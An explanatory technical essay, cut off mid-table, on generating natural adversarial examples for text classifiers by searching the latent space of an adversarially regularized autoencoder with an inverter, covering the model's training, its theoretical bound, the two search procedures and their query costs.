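# Searching an autoencoder's latent space for natural text adversaries: adversarially regularized autoencoders and the inverter

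## What a natural text adversary is and why it is sought in a continuous space

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a few categories, such as favourable or unfavourable for a film review. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier's answer changes. People make such inputs to attack classifiers and to test them, since an ordinary accuracy score does not show how small a change would be enough to alter an answer. Adversarial examples are easy to make for images but not for sentences, mainly because it is unclear what counts as a slight change to a sentence.

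Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, proposed a way around the difficulty. Their program turns a sentence into a short list of numbers, changes the numbers a little, turns the result back into a sentence and submits that sentence to the classifier, over and over, until the answer changes. Zhao and colleagues presented the work as a poster at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2018. The part that converts between sentences and numbers came from another group: Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, describe a sentence model, the ARAE, that had been in circulation since 2017. (The two first authors, Zhengli Zhao and Jake Zhao, are different people.)

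### Adversarial images and black boxes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would make it assign each one to a wrong category of their choosing. If x is the image (a list of pixel values between 0 and 1), r the change, f the classifier and l the wrong label, the problem is to make r as small as possible while f(x + r) = l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. This is hard to solve exactly, so they found approximate solutions. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, far too small to see. The network labelled every altered image shown in the paper an ostrich.

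This works as a test because a change too small to see does not alter what a picture shows, so nobody has to relabel the altered image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a much faster method, the fast gradient sign method, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the classifier's error to find which direction of change in each pixel increases the error, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in its direction. In their demonstration, the shift equaled the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

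Computing that gradient requires the classifier's internal parameters. Someone with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the answers, as is usual when testing a commercial service. Some classifiers, such as random forests, have no gradient even for someone with full access. The method of Zhengli Zhao and colleagues needs only the classifier's answer to each submitted sentence. Each submission is called a query, and the model under test is called the target classifier.

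### Textual entailment

The target text classifiers perform textual entailment. They receive two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decide how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Google Translate is also a target, but "adversary" has to be defined more loosely there.

The sentences come from SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 pairs that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected from about 2,500 online workers. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote one new caption for each of the three labels. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" the instructions gave these samples:

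- Entailment (definitely true of the photo): "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral (might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction (definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Four more people then labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and the majority label among the five counts as "correct". All five labels agreed for 58% of the pairs, and at least three agreed for 98%.

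The labels also depend on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which contradict each other only if they are the same boat. Under this convention, changing a single word can change the correct label. Replacing "outdoors" with "indoors" in "There are animals outdoors" turns the entailment into a contradiction, so a classifier should change its answer. Replacing "animals" with "dogs" makes the claim more specific, but the premise still entails it. That edit is label-preserving, because the correct label stays the same, but not meaning-preserving, which would require the new sentence to say the same thing as the old one.

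### Why the image methods fail on sentences

Samanta and Mehta (2017) point out in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* that any pixel value from 0 to 255 gives a valid picture. This isn't true of the vectors of numbers that a neural network uses to represent words. There is a gradient to follow, but it leads to points that don't correspond to any word.

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. It used a dictionary of 10,000 words, each represented by a vector of 128 numbers. They computed the direction in which a word's vector should move to change the classifier's answer, then substituted the dictionary word that lay most nearly in that direction. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews averaging 71 words, made the classifier get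 all 2,000 training reviews wrong. But one of the altered reviews reads "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", where the original began with "I". The change is obvious and makes the sentence unnatural. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

Keeping an edited sentence grammatical is not enough, because most edits change a sentence's meaning, as Jia and Liang observe in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). The original label therefore can't be assumed to apply to the edited sentence, and someone has to check it.

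Researchers in 2016 and 2017 edited the words of a text directly. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) searched for the smallest set of words whose deletion changes the classifier's label. They wanted to explain decisions about hotel reviews, so the shortened review didn't need to read naturally. Samanta and Mehta ranked the words of a text by their influence on the classifier. They then worked down the list, deleting adverbs, inserting adverbs before adjectives, or substituting synonyms and typing errors that are also real words ("god" for "good"), until the label changed.

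Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the end of the unchanged original text. They used about 50 hand-written rules to turn a question into a statement that resembles an answer but isn't one. Five crowdworkers then corrected each statement, and three more removed any that were ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer. The added sentences lowered the average score of sixteen reading-comprehension systems from 75% to 36%. Of these methods, theirs does the most to preserve the correct answer, but its rules fit only one task and people have to correct its sentences.

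Even with better tools, attacks can still change a text's meaning. One of the word-substitution attacks in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) changes "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news item. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses misspellings instead for this reason, citing a 2023 finding that 56.5% of one set of attacks changed the meaning.

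### Three tools for building the space

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues wanted to avoid rules and repairs. If every point in a space stood for a decent sentence, and neighbouring points stood for similar ones, a program could search that space as freely as image methods search pixel values. They built such a space from existing parts.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a sentence into a vector of fixed length, here 300 numbers, called the code, and the decoder writes a sentence from a code. Training adjusts both networks until the decoder's sentence matches the original. The space of codes is not yet suited to searching, because training uses only the codes of real sentences and doesn't determine what the decoder will write from a point between them. *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) reports that decoding points on a straight line between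 two sentences' codes in a plain autoencoder produced abrupt jumps and ungrammatical sentences.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to imitate a collection of examples. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into imitations, while a second, the critic, learns to tell them from the real examples. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) compares the two to counterfeiters and police. In the ARAE, the generator imitates the codes of sentences, not the sentences themselves. It turns a noise vector z into a vector that should pass for the code of a real sentence. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues use 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution for z and 300 numbers for the code. The search for adversaries takes place among the noise vectors. A small step there should lead to another plausible code, and so to another plausible sentence, though training only encourages this and doesn't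 guarantee it.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two distributions are, in this case the codes from the encoder and the codes from the generator. If each distribution is a heap of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows the advantage of this measure with two heaps that each sit on a single point, a distance t apart. Their Wasserstein distance is t, which shrinks steadily as the points approach each other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which the first GANs in effect minimized, has the same value for every t except zero, so a generator that relied on it would get no signal as it came closer. In training, the critic's scores are used to estimate the Wasserstein distance, and the generator adjusts to reduce it. The search for adversaries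 instead measures nearness by the distance between two noise vectors.

The networks described so far turn noise into sentences, but searching around a given sentence also requires getting from that sentence to noise. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues therefore added another network, the inverter, which maps a sentence's code back to a noise vector.

### The definition

With these parts in place, they define the natural adversary x* of a sentence x as follows:

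$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \underset{\tilde z}{\arg\min}\ \lVert \tilde z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

Here x is the original sentence. In the entailment experiments it is the hypothesis, and the premise stays fixed. I(x) is the noise vector that the inverter assigns to x, z̃ is a candidate noise vector, and the expression between the double bars is the distance between them. G(z̃) is the sentence generated from z̃, and f is the target classifier. The condition on the right requires a flip, meaning that f gives the new sentence a different label from the original. Among the noise vectors that produce a flip, "arg min" selects the one nearest to I(x). That vector is z*, its sentence is x*, and its distance from I(x) is the latent distance, Δz. For text, I(x) is shorthand for encoding x and then inverting the code, and G(z̃) is shorthand for generating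 a code from z̃ and then decoding it.

Like Szegedy and colleagues' work on images and Li and colleagues' work on word deletion, this method looks for the smallest change that alters a model's answer. Szegedy and colleagues measured change in pixel values, Li and colleagues counted deleted words, and this method measures distance between noise vectors. Its success therefore depends heavily on whether that distance agrees with what a reader would call a small change.

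The formula includes neither the correct label nor a requirement that x* mean the same as x. It only compares the classifier's output for x with its output for x*. A flip therefore counts even if the classifier was wrong about x and right about x*, and the change from "outdoors" to "indoors" counts too. Jia and Liang, by contrast, count an altered example as valid only if a human would still judge the recorded answer correct. Leaving out the label does let the method run on sentences that nobody has labelled. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small enough steps keep a sentence in its class. Checking whether this holds for their published sentences requires reading them.

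The formula also doesn't ensure that decoding I(x) gives back x. If mapping x to I(x) and decoding it alters the sentence enough to change the classifier's prediction, the nearest adversary is the decoded I(x) itself, at distance zero.

### The curve

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains "natural" as lying within the manifold of natural inputs, the thin region that real data occupy in the space of all possible classifier inputs. A sentence can be natural in this sense even if nobody found it in existing text. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in the plane, where all the data lie along a winding curve. The classifier gives one answer for points below a horizontal line and another for points above it. The input x lies on the curve, below the line.

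The shortest path from x to a different answer is straight up. An attack that searches the plane directly may well take it, but it ends at a point off the curve, where data never occur. The review that begins "Excellent wouldn't rent" is the textual counterpart of that point. The natural adversary lies to the left, where the curve rises above the line. It is farther from x in a straight line than the point directly above, but it is the nearest point on the curve with a different answer. The inverter and the generator make it easy to stay on the curve. The inverter maps the curve to a compact cloud of noise vectors, the search takes place in that cloud, and the generator maps each candidate back to the curve.

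The drawing makes text look slightly smoother than it is. A curve is continuous, but there are only finitely many sentences of up to ten words, the limit used in training the text model. Whole regions of the noise space must therefore decode to the same sentence, and the output jumps to a different sentence at a region's edge. The toy points also have no correct label, so the drawing shows how to keep an input plausible but doesn't show whether the classifier is wrong about it.

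### What kinds of evidence there are

Whether the method works for sentences as the drawing suggests depends on several empirical questions. The theory of the ARAE bears on how closely decoded sentences would resemble real ones if training reached its ideal. Query counts measure how much work a search takes. Measurements of the autoencoder can show whether nearby points decode to fluent, similar sentences, and readers can check each published adversary to see whether its correct label stayed the same. Comparisons between classifiers test a further claim by Zhengli Zhao and colleagues, that it takes a larger Δz to change a more accurate classifier's prediction. Human ratings can show whether people find the sentences grammatical and close to the originals. Later experiments with other sentence spaces and search methods help separate the merits of the general idea from those of one particular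 autoencoder.

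## How the sentence model and its inverter are built, and what theory promises

The text model has five networks. Four make up the ARAE: the encoder E, the decoder D, the generator G and the critic C. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues trained the fifth, the inverter I, after the other four. The critic is not used after training, so a search for adversaries runs only E, I, G and D.

### Training the ARAE

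Jake Zhao and colleagues train the ARAE in a loop of three steps and draw a fresh batch of sentences for each.

The loop begins with reconstruction. The encoder turns a sentence x into its code E(x). The decoder then predicts the sentence one word at a time, each word from the code and the words before it, and the probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. Encoder and decoder both adjust to reduce the reconstruction loss:

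$$L_{\text{rec}} = \operatorname*{avg}_{x}\bigl[-\log p(x \mid E(x))\bigr]$$

Here "avg" is the average over real sentences. A sentence to which the decoder assigns probability 1 adds 0 to the loss, one with probability ½ adds log 2 (about 0.69), and less probable sentences add more.

Next comes the critic, which gives a single score to any code. It adjusts to make the following gap as large as possible:

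$$\operatorname*{avg}_{x}\bigl[C(E(x))\bigr] - \operatorname*{avg}_{z}\bigl[C(G(z))\bigr]$$

The left-hand average runs over the codes of real sentences, and the right-hand one over codes that the generator makes from random noise vectors z. An unrestricted critic could widen the gap between them without limit by scaling up its scores. If its score may change by at most one unit for each unit of distance between codes (a 1-Lipschitz function), the largest possible gap is exactly the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of codes. Jake Zhao and colleagues impose this limit in a way they call naive, by clipping every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update. Clipping keeps the scores from changing too steeply but does not set the limit at one, so the gap is only a proxy for the distance. In June 2018 they replaced clipping in their published code with a gradient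 penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss that discourages slopes other than one.

In the last step the critic stays fixed while the encoder and the generator adjust to shrink the same gap. The generator moves its codes toward higher critic scores, and the encoder moves the codes of real sentences toward lower ones. In an ordinary GAN, only the generated examples move. Here the encoder also has to put its codes where a fairly simple generator can reach them, which is the "adversarial regularization" of the model's name. On its own, this step could be solved by giving every sentence the same code and having the generator always produce that code. Reconstruction prevents this, because the decoder could not tell the sentences apart.

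Together the steps aim at one objective, in which the number λ sets how much the match between codes counts against reconstruction:

$$\min\; L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\, W\bigl(\text{codes from } E,\ \text{codes from } G\bigr)$$

All the adversarial training operates on codes because they can change gradually. A critic that scored finished sentences could not easily pass its gradient back through the choice of each word, because that choice is discrete.

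Jake Zhao and colleagues scale each encoder code to length one. The generator's output is only constrained to have each number between −1 and 1, so the generator must learn the right length. They update the critic five times in every loop so that its estimate keeps up with the codes as they change. They also add random noise to the codes and reduce it to zero during training. They don't explain why, but the noise presumably trains the decoder to handle points slightly away from the codes of real sentences.

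### Why the prior is learned

A generative model needs a prior, a distribution from which to draw codes when there is no sentence to encode. The simplest choice is a fixed distribution, such as independent normal variables. The encoder then has to make the codes of real sentences match that distribution, and no generator is needed. This design is called an adversarial autoencoder.

When Jake Zhao and colleagues tried it on text, it suffered mode collapse, producing the same few sentences again and again. To measure this, they trained a language model on the generated sentences and tested how well it predicted real ones. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 980, compared with 82 for one trained on sentences from the ARAE. They also tried a variational autoencoder, the other standard design, but its decoder made no use of the code and generated sentences as a plain language model would.

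They addressed this by learning the prior. The noise vectors are still drawn from a fixed normal distribution, but the generator learns to transform them to match the distribution of the encoder's codes. They note that this constrains the codes much less than a fixed prior would, and found that using a small, simple network for the generator partly compensates.

The collapse may have more to do with their setup than with fixed priors. They mention a 2018 experiment that succeeded with a prior on a sphere. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) also reports stable training and almost perfect reconstruction for adversarial autoencoders with a fixed prior, although sentences decoded from random codes were poor. The learned prior is also why the search by Zhengli Zhao and colleagues needs an inverter, since the noise vectors, unlike the codes, have a simple, known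 distribution.

### The total variation bound

Training matches codes, but the aim is to match sentences. Jake Zhao and colleagues connect the two with a theorem about the total variation distance. Write P_data(x) for the probability of sentence x in the real data, and P_model(x) for its probability when somebody draws a random noise vector, runs the generator and decodes the result. The distance is

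$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\bigl|P_{\text{model}}(x) - P_{\text{data}}(x)\bigr|$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no sentence in common. The share of sentences with any given property can differ between the two by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.05 and 2% of the real sentences are ungrammatical, at most 7% of the model's sentences are.

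The theorem assumes that the codes of real sentences have exactly the same distribution as the codes from the generator. Under that condition, the printed bound is

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{2}{\log 2}\, L_{\text{rec}}$$

So a model that reconstructs well and matches its codes perfectly must also generate realistic sentences. The proof builds on an earlier result by Tolstikhin and colleagues about autoencoders of this kind.

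Encoding a real sentence x and decoding the result gives a pair, x and D(E(x)). Over many sentences, the first members follow the data distribution. The second members follow the model distribution, because the decoder receives codes distributed just like the generator's. The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest share of mismatched pairs that any way of pairing their members can achieve. Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, describe this distance as an optimal transport cost. Here, moving a sentence costs 1 if it has to become a different sentence, and 0 otherwise. Since the autoencoder provides one possible pairing, the distance can't exceed the share of sentences it reconstructs wrongly.

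Reconstruction loss limits that share in turn. Suppose the decoder always writes the most probable sentence for a code, and suppose this isn't x. Some other sentence is then at least as probable as x, so x has a probability of at most ½ and adds at least log 2 to the loss. A correct reconstruction adds at least 0. The share of wrong reconstructions is therefore at most L_rec / log 2, which gives

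$$\mathrm{TV} \;\le\; \text{share of wrong reconstructions} \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{rec}}}{\log 2}$$

This is half the printed bound. The difference comes from the last line of the proof in the ARAE paper's appendix, which equates the total variation distance with twice the transport cost. That is correct if total variation is defined as the sum of the differences, but the paper's main text puts a ½ in front of the sum, which makes the distance equal to the transport cost. For example, suppose the data is always sentence A, and the model produces A half the time and B the other half. The total variation distance is then ½ × (½ + ½) = ½. The best pairing of data and model sentences mismatches half the time, so the transport cost is also ½. The printed bound is still true, but it is twice as loose as it needs to be.

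Even the tighter bound is uninformative for the published model. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is useful only if the loss is below log 2, about 0.69 per sentence. Jake Zhao and colleagues measured an average reconstruction error of 2.19 for the ARAE on intact sentences, which gives a bound of 3.2 when divided by log 2. A plain autoencoder had a lower error, 1.06, but its bound is still above 1. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.035, which means giving the correct sentence a probability of roughly 97%.

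### Where practice departs from the theorem

In practice, training can't enforce an exact match between the two distributions of codes, so it instead uses the penalty λW, which discourages a mismatch but doesn't rule it out.

An exact match is impossible with the networks as built. There are finitely many sentences of limited length, and the encoder gives each one a single code, so the codes of real sentences are isolated points. The generator is continuous, meaning that its output code changes gradually as the noise vector does, so it can't produce several isolated points without also producing codes in between. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing encoders that choose each sentence's code at random from a region, but the ARAE's encoder does not do that once the training noise has faded.

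Without further assumptions, a small penalty also can't replace the exact match. Two clusters of codes a tiny distance apart have a tiny Wasserstein distance even if they share no point. If the boundary between two sentences' regions runs between the clusters, the decoder produces one sentence for all codes in the first cluster and a different sentence for all codes in the second, so the total variation distance between the two sentence distributions is 1. Ruling this out requires knowing that the decoder's output stays the same for some distance around each real code.

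Jake Zhao and colleagues checked some consequences of a match between the generator's codes and the encoder's. The average length of the generator's codes quickly approached that of the encoder's, and after several passes through the data the two sets had about the same total variance. Zhao and colleagues also prove that such averages must converge if the Wasserstein distance goes to zero. The converse does not hold, since two sets of codes can agree in average length and total variance and still lie in different places.

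The other departure from the theorem is in decoding. The theorem requires the most probable sentence for each code, but finding it would mean comparing an enormous number of candidates. Jake Zhao and colleagues instead use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable word at each position in turn and can miss the most probable sentence.

The bound still holds for the sentences that greedy decoding produces. If greedy decoding returns a sentence other than x, then at the first word where the two differ, the decoder chose a word at least as probable as the one in x. The word in x therefore had a probability of at most ½. The probability of x is a product that includes this factor, so it is also at most ½, which is all the proof requires. The problem is with the codes, and Jake Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that practice involves many approximations to the transport objective. They leave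 measuring the gap to future work.

### What a match in aggregate leaves open

Suppose all the conditions held and the total variation distance were small. A search for adversaries would still need more than that.

Total variation describes sentences drawn at random, but the search stays near one sentence and keeps only candidates that change the target classifier's prediction. Garbled sentences may well change it more often than fluent ones. If so, a model that garbles one sentence in a hundred could satisfy the bound even though a much larger share of the adversaries are garbled.

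The theorem also doesn't determine which sentences are neighbours. Its cost function treats every wrong sentence as equally wrong, so "A dog is running" in place of "Some dogs are running" is as bad as any jumble of words. Shen and colleagues proved that when training sentences are paired one to one with an equal number of codes, the best reconstruction loss that a newly trained decoder can reach is the same for every pairing. This is because the loss treats sentences as distinct labels and contains no information about which of them resemble each other.

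Their proof is for a fixed prior, but the reasoning seems to carry over to the ARAE, because the critic scores only the codes, and shuffling them leaves the collection unchanged.

The researchers demonstrated the problem on artificial data. They generated five random strings of 50 zeros and ones, then made 100 variants of each by flipping each digit with probability 0.2. An adversarial autoencoder with two-number codes learned to reconstruct all 500 variants perfectly, and its codes matched the prior about as closely as the training objective can measure. But the five groups of variants were mixed together in the code space. When the researchers corrupted the inputs during training and trained the model to restore the uncorrupted strings, the groups separated.

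How far this applies to real sentences depends on the assumption that the encoder can learn any mapping. A trained encoder processes all sentences with the same weights, so two sentences that share most of their words often get similar codes. The simple generator may also encourage order in the latent space. But the training objective does not require either tendency, so we have to measure whether nearby codes in an ARAE represent similar sentences.

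### The 2018 text model

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues built their text model on the published ARAE code and kept most of its dimensions, including the sizes of the latent codes and noise vectors. The decoder is a single-layer LSTM with 300 units, a network that generates one word at a time while updating a memory of the words so far. The generator and inverter are multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function.

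The main change is in the encoder. The original ARAE reads a sentence with an LSTM and uses the final state of its memory as the code. Zhengli Zhao and colleagues instead use a four-layer convolutional network because it produced more coherent sentences, though they report no figures for the improvement. Each layer slides small pattern detectors along the sentence, and the four layers have 300, 500, 700 and 1,000 of them. The paper lists only three window sizes (five, five and three positions) and three step sizes (two positions each), and does not explain how the remaining layer works. A step of two positions makes a layer's output about half as long as its input.

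Zhengli Zhao and colleagues had to balance the sizes of the generator, the critic and the inverter carefully to avoid collapse during training. Jake Zhao and colleagues describe the ARAE as quite sensitive to its training settings and note that they tested it only on simple material, such as short sentences. Retraining the model on other text may therefore produce a noticeably better or worse space to search.

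### The inverter

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues train the inverter to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$\min_{I}\; \operatorname*{avg}_{x}\,\bigl\lVert G(I(E(x))) - E(x)\bigr\rVert \;+\; \operatorname*{avg}_{z}\,\bigl[\mathrm{JSD}\bigl(z,\, I(G(z))\bigr)\bigr]$$

The left-hand part inverts a real sentence's code to a noise vector, runs the generator on that vector, and measures how far the result is from the original code. The right-hand part generates a code from random noise, inverts it, and compares the recovered noise with the original noise using the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

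That comparison also helps keep the inverter's output similar to the inputs the generator was trained on. A vector of 100 independent standard normal numbers nearly always has a length close to 10, so almost all of the generator's training inputs had about that length. If the inverter mapped a sentence to a much shorter or longer vector, the generator would receive an input unlike those.

The formula is still puzzling. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two probability distributions each depart from their average, but a noise vector isn't a probability distribution. About half of its numbers are negative, and they don't add up to 1. For images, Zhengli Zhao and colleagues use the ordinary distance between the two vectors, which doesn't have this problem. For text, the formula can be read in at least two ways.

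One possibility is that each vector first becomes a list of 100 positive numbers that add up to one, for example through softmax, the function classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. This fits the way the formula is written, with a separate divergence for every z. But softmax depends only on the differences between a vector's numbers, so this part of the loss wouldn't penalize an inverter that added 5 to every number.

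The other reading compares a batch of noise vectors with a batch of recovered ones. This fits the stated aim of keeping the inverted vectors normally distributed, but it ties each recovered vector much more loosely to its original. An inverter that returned −z instead of z for every code would satisfy the comparison perfectly, because −z has the same distribution as z. Only the left-hand part of the loss would then connect each sentence to the right place.

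The paper does not make clear which reading is correct. The reimplementation in OpenAttack, an open-source toolkit of attacks on text classifiers, does not resolve the question either, because it loads a pretrained inverter. On either reading, the left-hand part of the loss is what keeps a particular sentence near its own code, so the limits of that part matter most.

The clearest of those limits is that it compares codes and never runs the decoder. The inverter can do well by returning a code very close to E(x), but if the edge of a region lies between the two codes, the decoder writes a different sentence.

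The generator's dimensions also limit what the inverter can recover. The generator turns 100 numbers into 300, so its outputs cover at most a 100-dimensional surface within the 300-dimensional space of codes. If a sentence's code lies off that surface, no noise vector produces it, and even a perfect inverter can only find the nearest point on the surface. Training the encoder against the critic pulls codes toward the surface, but it acts on the codes as a collection, so the codes of individual sentences, especially unusual ones, can remain some distance from it.

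### One sentence through the chain

All the parts come together when the search produces a candidate. If x is the original sentence and ε a small random vector of 100 numbers, the candidate is

$$\tilde{x} = D\bigl(G(I(E(x)) + \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

Zhengli Zhao and colleagues illustrate their model with sentences such as "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach". The encoder and the inverter turn this sentence into a noise vector, the search adds ε, and the generator and the decoder turn the sum into a new sentence. One result in the paper is "Some dogs are running on a grassy field".

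The change from beach to field could have come from ε or from the sentence's round trip through four networks. Decoding with ε set to zero would show whether the round trip alone changes the word. The paper does not print such unperturbed decodes, so the example does not establish the cause.

With ε at zero, an error can arise in two ways. First, the autoencoder may fail, so that D(E(x)) differs from x. Such failures could be common, since the ARAE's reconstruction error of 2.19 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct sentence, although that figure is for the original LSTM encoder, not the convolutional one. Second, the autoencoder may work, but mapping E(x) to noise and back may cause an error, because G(I(E(x))) differs slightly from E(x) and the decoder is sensitive to the difference.

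Such errors can cause flips by themselves. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis is "There are animals outdoors", and the unperturbed chain returns "There are children outdoors". Even a good classifier would stop predicting "entailment". Because very small values of ε mostly decode to the same sentence as ε = 0, the search would find a flip almost immediately and record a tiny latent distance. That distance would make the classifier look fragile even though the reconstruction error caused the flip.

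A flip of this kind still exposes a mistake by the classifier if the new sentence is fluent and its correct label is unchanged, but the latent distance no longer measures how much change the classifier can withstand. Submitting the unperturbed decode to the target classifier would identify these cases with a single extra query, but neither search procedure in the 2018 paper includes that check.

OpenAttack's version for SNLI also never decodes the inverted vector alone. It encodes the hypothesis, inverts the resulting code, adds noise, runs the generator, decodes the output, and tests each result against the attack's goal. It also introduces a new error by cutting its input to ten positions, one of which holds a start marker, so a ten-word hypothesis loses its last word before encoding.

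The toolkit's default setting, meant for a collection of film-review sentences, uses neither the inverter nor the generator. The code passes the sentence through the autoencoder once, with a noise option switched on, and returns the output as an adversary if the classifier's prediction meets the goal. A programmer's comment there reads "Something maybe wrong here". An attack run with this setting tests how a classifier responds to imperfect reconstruction and does not involve any search.

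Zhengli Zhao and colleagues recognised that an inaccurate inverter sends the search to the wrong neighbourhood. They found that fine-tuning the inverted vector while the trained networks stay fixed can further refine the adversaries, but they give no procedure or figures. The natural way is to start from I(E(x)) and adjust its 100 numbers by gradient descent until the generator's output is as close as possible to E(x). This needs no access to the target classifier's internals, because the generator belongs to whoever runs the search. It would correct the inverter's mistakes, but it could not reach a code that the generator cannot produce or help with a sentence that the decoder gets wrong even from its exact code.

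## The two search procedures and what they cost in queries

Both search procedures test random points around z′, the noise vector that the inverter assigns to the original sentence. Iterative stochastic search starts at z′ and works outward, while hybrid shrinking search starts with a wide ball around z′ and works inward. In the 2017 version of the paper, Zhengli Zhao and colleagues presented only the iterative search and suggested a coarse-to-fine strategy as a later improvement. They added the hybrid search in the 2018 version.

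### Iterative stochastic search

The iterative search has two settings. N is the number of random vectors in each round, and Δr is how much farther out each round goes. For text, N is 100 and Δr is 0.01. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Submit the original sentence x to the target classifier and record the answer, y = f(x). Compute z′ and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random vectors ε with lengths between r and r + Δr.
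3. Decode each z′ + ε into a sentence, submit it, and keep it if the answer differs from y.
4. If no sentence changed the answer, increase r by Δr and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, return the kept sentence with the shortest ε.

The points in each round lie in a thin shell around z′. The innermost shell covers distances from 0 to 0.01, the next from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. Every point in a shell is closer to z′ than any point in the shells outside it, so the search can stop at the first shell that contains a flip. Choosing the shortest ε within that shell improves the distance by at most 0.01.

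These shells are very thin. Two random noise vectors are typically about 14 apart, more than a thousand times the thickness of a shell. In the first few rounds, many of the 100 points may well decode to the same sentence as z′, and the procedure submits that sentence again each time.

In the 2017 pseudocode, the elements of each random vector, rather than its length, lie between r and r + Δr, and r increases before the first round. Taken literally, this makes each of the 100 elements greater than 0.01, so the vector's length is at least 0.1 and typically about 0.15. But the same version of the paper reports a mean adversary distance of 0.12 for one classifier, which is too short for that procedure. The program therefore probably used lengths from the start, as the 2018 pseudocode does.

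### The cost of searching outward

A search that ends at distance Δz has passed through about Δz/Δr shells and submitted N sentences in each, so

$$\text{queries} \approx N \times \frac{\Delta z}{\Delta r}$$

The exact query count rounds the number of shells up and adds one query for the original sentence. Apart from these adjustments, the number of queries is proportional to the distance, so the mean distance is enough to estimate the mean number of queries.

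The 2018 version reports mean distances of 0.12 for an entailment classifier that averages a sentence's word vectors, 0.14 for one that uses an LSTM, and 0.26 for the TreeLSTM, which also uses the sentence's grammatical structure. These distances correspond to about 1,200, 1,400 and 2,600 queries per sentence.

For images of handwritten digits, N is 5,000 and Δr is again 0.01. The mean distances are 1.24 for a random forest and 1.61 for LeNet, a small convolutional network. An outward search would need about 620,000 queries per image for the random forest and 805,000 for LeNet.

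These query counts are estimates, not published figures. They apply the iterative search's query rate to the 2018 mean distances, which come from the hybrid search. The iterative search might have stopped nearer or farther away. The 2017 version reports distances from the iterative search itself, which allow a check. Its means were 0.12, 0.14 and 0.17 for text, or about 1,200, 1,400 and 1,700 queries, and 1.37 and 1.75 for digits, or about 685,000 and 875,000 queries. These counts are of the same order as the estimates from the 2018 distances.

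In 2017 the researchers ran a search from each of 1,260 test sentences against each of the three entailment classifiers, which comes to about 5.4 million queries. Searching from 100 digit images against two classifiers would have taken about 156 million. So many queries are feasible when the classifier is a small model on the researchers' own machine, which can process a whole round as one batch.

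The searches against Google Translate, a commercial service, used the same generator and inverter as the entailment searches. If they ended at similar distances, each would have needed a thousand or more translations.

The researchers acknowledge that the search requires a lot of computation and is less efficient than following a gradient, but they point out that it takes place in a compact space. For example, a digit image has 784 pixels, while its noise vector has only 64 numbers.

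For text, a program could easily save queries by storing the classifier's outputs and submitting only new sentences, since a fixed classifier always gives the same output for the same sentence. Neither version of the pseudocode does this. The program would still have to decode every vector, but decoding uses no queries. The number of queries saved depends on how large a region of the noise space each sentence occupies. Storing outputs would not help much with images, because almost every vector produces a slightly different picture.

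### Hybrid shrinking search

The hybrid search also needs a starting radius and a number B that determines when it stops. The paper gives no value for either.

Its first stage starts with a lower limit l of 0 and an upper limit r equal to the starting radius. Each round draws N vectors with lengths between l and r. If any of them causes a flip, r becomes the length of the shortest one that does, and l returns to 0. If none does, l moves halfway to r. The stage ends when the gap between l and r is smaller than Δr.

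The final stage searches inward in thin shells, sampling from r − Δr to r in each round. If a round finds a flip, r decreases to that flip's distance and the failure count resets to zero. Otherwise, r decreases by Δr and the count goes up by one. The search ends after B failures in a row, or when r reaches zero, and returns the nearest flip it has found.

The following trace uses invented flips, a starting radius of 1 and the text settings.

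| Round | Distances sampled | Nearest flip | Limits afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0 and 0.40 |
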